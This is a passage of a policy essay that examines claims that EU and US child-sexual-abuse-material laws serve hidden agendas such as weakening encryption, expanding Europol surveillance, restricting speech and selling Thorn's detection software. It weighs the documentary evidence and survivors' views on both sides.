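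Prosecutors sometimes charge sympathetic defendants even where the law sets no minimum sentence. In 2018 a British woman, disturbed by an abuse video, sent it to her sister Robyn Williams, a senior police officer, hoping the man in it would be caught. Nobody suggested that either woman had a sexual interest in it. A jury convicted the woman of distributing the video and Williams of possessing it, and the court sentenced both to unpaid work. Williams had failed to report the video, which was a serious lapse for a police officer, but the case shows that a good motive may offer little protection.

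The fear of loopholes is reasonable for a vague exception such as "good intentions", which any offender could claim. It is much less reasonable for a defence with conditions that a court can check, such as a small number of images, a prompt report to the police and no copies kept. Someone with thousands of files could not meet them. Germany could add such a defence for people who pass on a picture only to stop or report abuse, and keep prosecutors' discretion for unforeseen cases. Parents and teachers would then know in advance what the law allowed them to do.

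## Claims that the laws serve other agendas

Many opponents of these laws think child protection is a pretext. They make four claims: that governments want to weaken encryption, that police want a surveillance system they can later use against other crimes, that legislators want to restrict lawful speech, and that vendors want to sell detection software. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a charity's interest in selling software does not show what a police agency wants. Most of the available documents concern the EU's CSA Regulation, because journalists used freedom-of-information laws to obtain letters, emails and minutes about it.

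### Weakening encryption

The encrypted messaging service Signal describes the EU plan as mass scanning "under the guise of protecting children". Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, suspected that police and intelligence agencies wanted to undermine encryption and were letting child-protection groups lead the campaign. He was speaking to Le Monde and its partners for their 2023 investigation, *The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance* (European Press Prize).

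The investigation's best evidence for this claim concerns the WeProtect Global Alliance, which EU, British and American authorities launched and later turned into a formally independent foundation. Its board included a senior Interpol officer, an official from the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates, and Antonio Labrador Jimenez, who played a central part in drafting the Commission's proposal. In July 2022 he briefed the other board members on the proposal, and they discussed media strategy. Security officials were therefore close to the campaign, but the investigation quotes no document in which any of them says the goal was to weaken encryption.

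Supporters can reply that anyone who wants to find CSAM in private messages will want to search encrypted ones too, whatever their other motives. Governments' later actions are better evidence of their aims. They provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law, and Parliament also insisted on excluding them from the temporary rules, as Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) reported. France's representative counted this as a concession to Parliament, according to anoni.net's summary of the leaked German cable. Governments evidently wanted access to encrypted messages, but they kept fighting for the rest of the law without it, which would make little sense if breaking encryption had been their only aim. The Irish presidency recently proposed deleting the clause that protects encryption, so the exclusion could still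 be reversed.

### Extending the system to other crimes

The second claim is better documented. In July 2022, weeks after the Commission published its proposal, Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, met the head of the Commission's home affairs department. *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* (Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini, 2023) cites minutes showing that Europol asked for unfiltered access to the data from scanning and for the technology to cover other crimes. "There are other crime areas that would benefit from detection," the agency told the Commission. A likely reason appears in Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, which reports that a Europol official said at a 2022 meeting with the department that the agency needed good data to train algorithms.

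The Commission official said they understood these wishes but told Europol to be realistic, "given the many sensitivities around the proposal". This was a political objection that did not reject the idea itself. Still, Europol does not write EU law, and the positions now under negotiation cover only child sexual abuse. Europol also has an ordinary reason to want the scanning to continue. In March 2026 De Bolle called the material crucial to criminal investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

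Much of what critics cite is prediction, and a request to extend scanning does not show that it has been extended. Anderson expected that after the next terrorist attack no lawmaker would oppose scanning for other serious crimes. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said that using the technology more widely would mean "crossing the Rubicon" towards mass surveillance. Two researchers at Imperial College, Ana-Maria Cretu and Shubham Jain, demonstrated that someone could secretly adapt client-side scanning to recognise faces, though they did not show that anyone has done so.

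Some real expansions are on record:

| What expanded | From | To | How far it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty | CSAM | Also child sex trafficking and online enticement, since 2024 | Still child exploitation |
| EU interim regulation | Expiry in August 2024 | Expiry in April 2028 | Longer, but for the same offences |
| Europol's use of hacked messages | Passing data between police forces | Building AI models | A new use, but the data did not come from CSAM scanning |

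In 2020 and 2021, police broke into several encrypted phone networks used by criminals. Europol's main role was to pass the data between national forces, but it also kept copies and planned to develop seven machine-learning models to run on more than 60 million messages from one network, EncroChat. Inspectors from the European Data Protection Supervisor found almost no documentation from when Europol was developing the models. Europol paused the work and never used the models in investigations.

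None of these cases involved using CSAM scanning to investigate unrelated crimes. But the EncroChat episode shows that the agency asking for broader access had recently found a new use for data it already held. It also shows that a watchdog with access to the files can interrupt such a plan. Both points matter for the CSA Regulation because the danger of such reuse depends more on who could stop officials later than on what they intend now.

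In October 2024 Europol signed a contract for facial recognition software called NeoFace Watch. Europol says only trained specialists in its child-exploitation unit use it, but the software could also be used for other work. An internal roadmap from 2023 lists 25 possible AI models, including one to extract biometric features. Critics now have few examples of child-protection tools being used for other purposes, but they will have one if other units start using NeoFace Watch.

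### Restricting lawful speech

Free-speech groups such as FIRE warn that vaguely worded laws could let governments censor lawful material. They can point to harm that has already occurred. Quebec police arrested a novelist over a horror story that condemned abuse, and some American websites removed lawful sections after Congress passed FOSTA. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also gives platforms good reason to delete material before checking whether it is lawful.

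Careless drafting explains these effects at least as well as a wish to censor does. The published EU documents contain no request to restrict speech comparable to Europol's request for wider scanning. Several legislatures have also included protections that a censor would leave out, such as the Texas exception for works of serious artistic or political value. Of the four claims, the censorship claim has the weakest evidence of intent, although its supporters are right about some of the consequences. Legislators who are told that a bill will cover novels and pass it unchanged have accepted that it will censor some work, even if they do not want it to.

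### Selling detection software

Arda Gerkens, who ran the Dutch reporting hotline Offlimits until September 2023, said that "companies pretending to be NGOs" had too much influence on the EU proposal. She named Thorn, a registered non-profit that sells software for detecting CSAM. Its customers include OpenAI, Vimeo and the US Department of Homeland Security, which had spent $4.3 million on licences since 2018. In 2022 Thorn paid the lobbying firm FGS Global more than €600,000.

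Thorn's representatives met the staff of every senior commissioner with a say in security or digital policy. A few days before the Commission published its proposal, Ylva Johansson, then home affairs commissioner, wrote to Thorn's director that Thorn had helped provide the evidence the draft was based on. Soon afterwards Thorn offered to help create a database for the EU Centre, a new agency that would approve scanning technology and supply it to smaller companies. The Centre might therefore later approve or buy Thorn's own products.

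When a journalist asked for four documents about the Commission's meetings with Thorn, the Commission refused to release more of them, arguing that Thorn had only provided expertise and had not tried to influence the proposal. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request concerning EU legislation* (2024) points out that this contradicted the Commission's own description of the documents as concerning "business strategy on deployment of Thorn products" and Thorn's views on legislation. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration.

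Her finding about secrecy is serious, but she did not find that Thorn had dictated the law. The Commission was more open in another case. It identified 121 documents about preparing the proposal and gave wide access to 88, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access to documents*.

A second inquiry concerned two Europol employees who moved to Thorn. One told Europol of his move about two months before he left at the end of 2021, and kept working on matters directly related to his future employer. A staff committee had recommended conditions on the move, but because of a human error the deciding officials apparently never considered them and approved it unconditionally. The European Ombudsman called this maladministration in her *Decision on how the EU Agency for Law Enforcement Cooperation (Europol) dealt*. She did not object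 to Europol's decision on the other employee, who joined Thorn's board in 2023, because Europol had recognised the possible conflict of interest and set conditions. Europol said there was no sign of an actual conflict, but agreed to revise its procedures.

Thorn's defenders reasonably answer some of this criticism by saying that officials who write a law on detection need to talk to people who build detection tools, and that a non-profit has no shareholders to enrich. Europol says it has not considered any Thorn model for use. Emails obtained by Computer Weekly show the agency asking Thorn for help getting classifiers to evaluate, but the emails came from a project in which Thorn was only one participant, so both accounts may be true.

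The documents establish privileged access and a conflict of interest, but they do not show that the Commission proposed the law to help Thorn sell software. Thorn's lobbying has also achieved much less so far than Thorn wanted. Computer Weekly reports that Thorn pushed for every messaging company in the EU to be required to use AI classifiers. The Council has dropped compulsory scanning, and Parliament would limit it to suspects and known images, which can be detected without a classifier.

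### How supporters campaigned

Thorn belonged to the European Child Sexual Abuse Legislation Advocacy Group, a coalition backing the proposal. The coalition's members had received at least €24 million since 2019 from one American charity, the Oak Foundation. Oak also gave $10.3 million to create the Brave Movement, a survivors' campaign that appeared a few weeks before the proposal. Brave hired its European campaign manager from Johansson's department, where the manager had spent five months as an intern promoting the law. According to an internal strategy note from November 2022, Javier Zarzalejos, who still leads the negotiations for Parliament, asked Brave to mobilise survivors in countries such as Germany.

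This was a professional campaign with close links to the officials it was meant to persuade. Voters should know that when they see survivors and a commissioner together outside Parliament. But according to the note, the campaign's main objective was to get the law passed and set a precedent for other countries, which Brave also called for publicly. The note is evidence of coordination and, if anything, counts against a hidden purpose.

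In 2023 the European Commission advertised its proposed law on child sexual abuse material on X to people in the Netherlands, whose government had doubts about it. The Commission chose its audience partly by politics, excluding users interested in terms such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Christian", according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that filed a complaint. On 13 December 2024 (the date in noyb's case record, *C073-01 European Commission*), the European Data Protection Supervisor ruled that the Commission had illegally processed sensitive data about people's political views. It reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it, because the Commission had stopped the practice.

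The Commission told reporters that it regularly updated its guidance for social media staff and outside contractors, according to Euronews (2023). This is less convincing because Meta had already taken down similar adverts by the same department in June 2022. The Commission asked citizens to trust it with a law about their private messages, and broke privacy law to promote it. That is a good reason to want independent oversight, but it does not show that the Commission had any aim beyond winning the argument.

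### The opponents' interests

Opponents of these laws also have a stake in the outcome. Signal depends on its promise that nobody else can read its users' messages, so compulsory scanning would threaten its existence. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, warned that scanning on the proposed scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars indefinitely. She may be right, but she has an interest in the debate, as Thorn does when it describes the benefits.

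Journalists and campaigners also gain from the controversy. The German news site netzpolitik.org is critical of the law and has published many of the leaked negotiating papers, which are genuine evidence whoever publishes them. Reuter's article there on 2 December 2026 carried an appeal for €365,719 in donations so that the site could keep sounding the alarm. Its journalist Andre Meister was also among the editors credited on the 2023 investigation, which traced the money behind supporters of the law but not behind opponents such as European Digital Rights, an association of civil-liberties groups. The lack of similar revelations about opponents is therefore not proof that there is nothing to reveal.

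Some opponents also exaggerate. noyb describes the law as one that could allow authorities to read online chats, although under the proposal companies would do the scanning and report what they found. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, complained in *Online child sexual abuse* (Smith, 2025) that the slogan "chat control" makes ordinary safety measures look like state surveillance. Her complaint is fairer for voluntary hash matching than for the compulsory scanning that the Commission proposed in 2022. The IWF also has its own interests in the debate, since it belongs to the coalition that campaigned for the law, produces technology for identifying CSAM, and receives money from large internet companies.

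The large technology companies have reasons both to support and to oppose the proposed law. Google, Meta and Microsoft scan voluntarily, and the Council's version would give them legal certainty while leaving the decision to them. Compulsory orders would cost them money and reduce their control. Privacy groups have also challenged technology companies, which is hard to explain if the groups are working for the industry. noyb has filed a complaint against X over the Commission's adverts, and GFF, a German civil-liberties group, criticises Facebook's voluntary scanning as well as the proposed law.

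### Survivors on both sides

Supporters and opponents of the laws both claim to speak for survivors. Just before the temporary rules lapsed in April 2026, more than 240 organisations, including survivor groups, condemned the EU's failure to renew them, according to Thorn (2026). Detection can reduce the number of strangers who see recordings of a survivor's abuse.

Dorothée Hahne, who coordinates a group of German survivors campaigning against the proposal, fears that it would stop people from seeking help online. She told DW it would be like having therapy with a police officer in the room. Hanff, a survivor and privacy expert who ran an early online support group and worked with police to trace people who shared CSAM, asked members of the European Parliament not to let a scanning proposal be rushed through, and to read it before voting. He also argued that scanning cannot stop abuse, because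 the abuse happens before anyone shares the images. Each image does show past abuse, but the child may still be suffering abuse when a company finds the first picture, as the boy in Louisiana was.

Child-protection organisations are divided too. Germany's Child Protection Association, which has 50,000 members, opposes scanning encrypted private messages because children also have a right to confidential communication, as Brussels Signal (2025) reported.

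People choose to join campaign groups, so neither side's members show what most survivors think. The experiences of Brave's members are just as real whoever funds the group, and scanning could still be effective even though Hahne opposes it. Survivors disagree partly because they need different things. One may most want to stop old images from circulating, while another may need a private place to talk about what happened.

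### Why motive does not settle the question

The motives behind a law do not determine whether it works. A hash list that blocks a survivor's pictures does so whether the company that sold the software wanted to help her or to make money. Members of Congress who voted for FOSTA may have wanted to rescue children, but investigators found it harder to trace victims after the market moved overseas.

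Motives matter because someone with a financial interest may choose flattering figures, so officials should ask for independent tests. Motives also help predict how people will use vague powers, which is why Europol's request deserves more attention than Thorn's sales.

Most of the evidence in this dispute is weak because sincere sponsors and sponsors with another agenda would behave alike. Suppose someone initially thinks that a sponsor is equally likely to be either kind. If 80% of sincere sponsors and 90% of the others would consult the leading software vendor, learning that a sponsor did so raises the probability of another agenda only from 50% to 53%. If 10% of sincere sponsors and 60% of the others would reject a less intrusive measure that protected just as many children, learning of a rejection raises the probability from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but they show why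 rejecting such a measure would be much stronger evidence of another agenda than meeting with a vendor.

The table applies four tests for such conduct to the EU scanning rules and to the STOP CSAM Act, the American bill that would let survivors sue companies. The tests are whether sponsors accept narrower means to the same end, whether the statute limits what the authorities may do with the system and its data, whether officials exempt themselves, and whether money also goes to investigators and victims.

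| Test | EU scanning rules | STOP CSAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower means | Mixed: governments dropped compulsory scanning but reject searches limited to suspects | Untested: the bill covers recklessness, not just ignored notices |
| Limits on use | Partial: only child sexual abuse, but legislators keep extending the deadline | Good: victims can sue only over CSAM and child exploitation |
| Exemption for officials | Depends on the final text | Hardly relevant, because lawsuits search nobody's messages |
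| Money for investigators and victims | Weak so far | Damages for survivors, but not money for police |

The first result for the EU is less damaging to governments than it looks. Rudl reports that the Commission called Parliament's negotiators extremely unyielding. The targeted searches the negotiators want would miss offenders whom nobody suspects, so they are not a narrower way to reach the same end. A fairer test would be whether governments accept independent approval of search plans, or a legal limit on the share of messages that companies may scan. If governments refused such measures without showing that important cases would be lost, suspicion of their motives would be more justified.

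A sincere sponsor should find it easy to accept limits on use. The final law could forbid using the system or its data for any purpose other than combating child sexual abuse, require independent audits of the hash lists, and make misuse a crime. A later parliament could repeal these limits, but it would have to do so in public. Europol's 2022 request is a reason to have them even if everyone now negotiating is sincere.

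An exemption for ministers or police would suggest that officials do not trust the software with their own messages. An exemption for lawyers would instead protect their clients. The German Bar Association has asked for that protection, according to Reuter.

Funding is a good test of whether a government's aim is to protect children, because somebody has to investigate the leads that scanning produces. The Commission's home affairs department gave WeProtect almost €1 million for a summit and for work on police cooperation. Meanwhile, INHOPE has warned that some hotlines were about to lose their funding. A government that wants more detection but won't pay people to act on the results is not giving children the protection it promises, though it may simply be short of money rather than pursuing another agenda.

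The STOP CSAM Act raises less concern about surveillance because the right to sue it creates gives no agency access to anyone's messages. However, while the bill says that using end-to-end encryption is not an independent basis for liability, it lets courts consider encryption as evidence. A plaintiff could cite it to argue that a company was reckless, and a cautious company might drop encryption rather than risk a trial. The sponsors could make this less likely by excluding such evidence, and survivors could still sue a company that ignored their reports.
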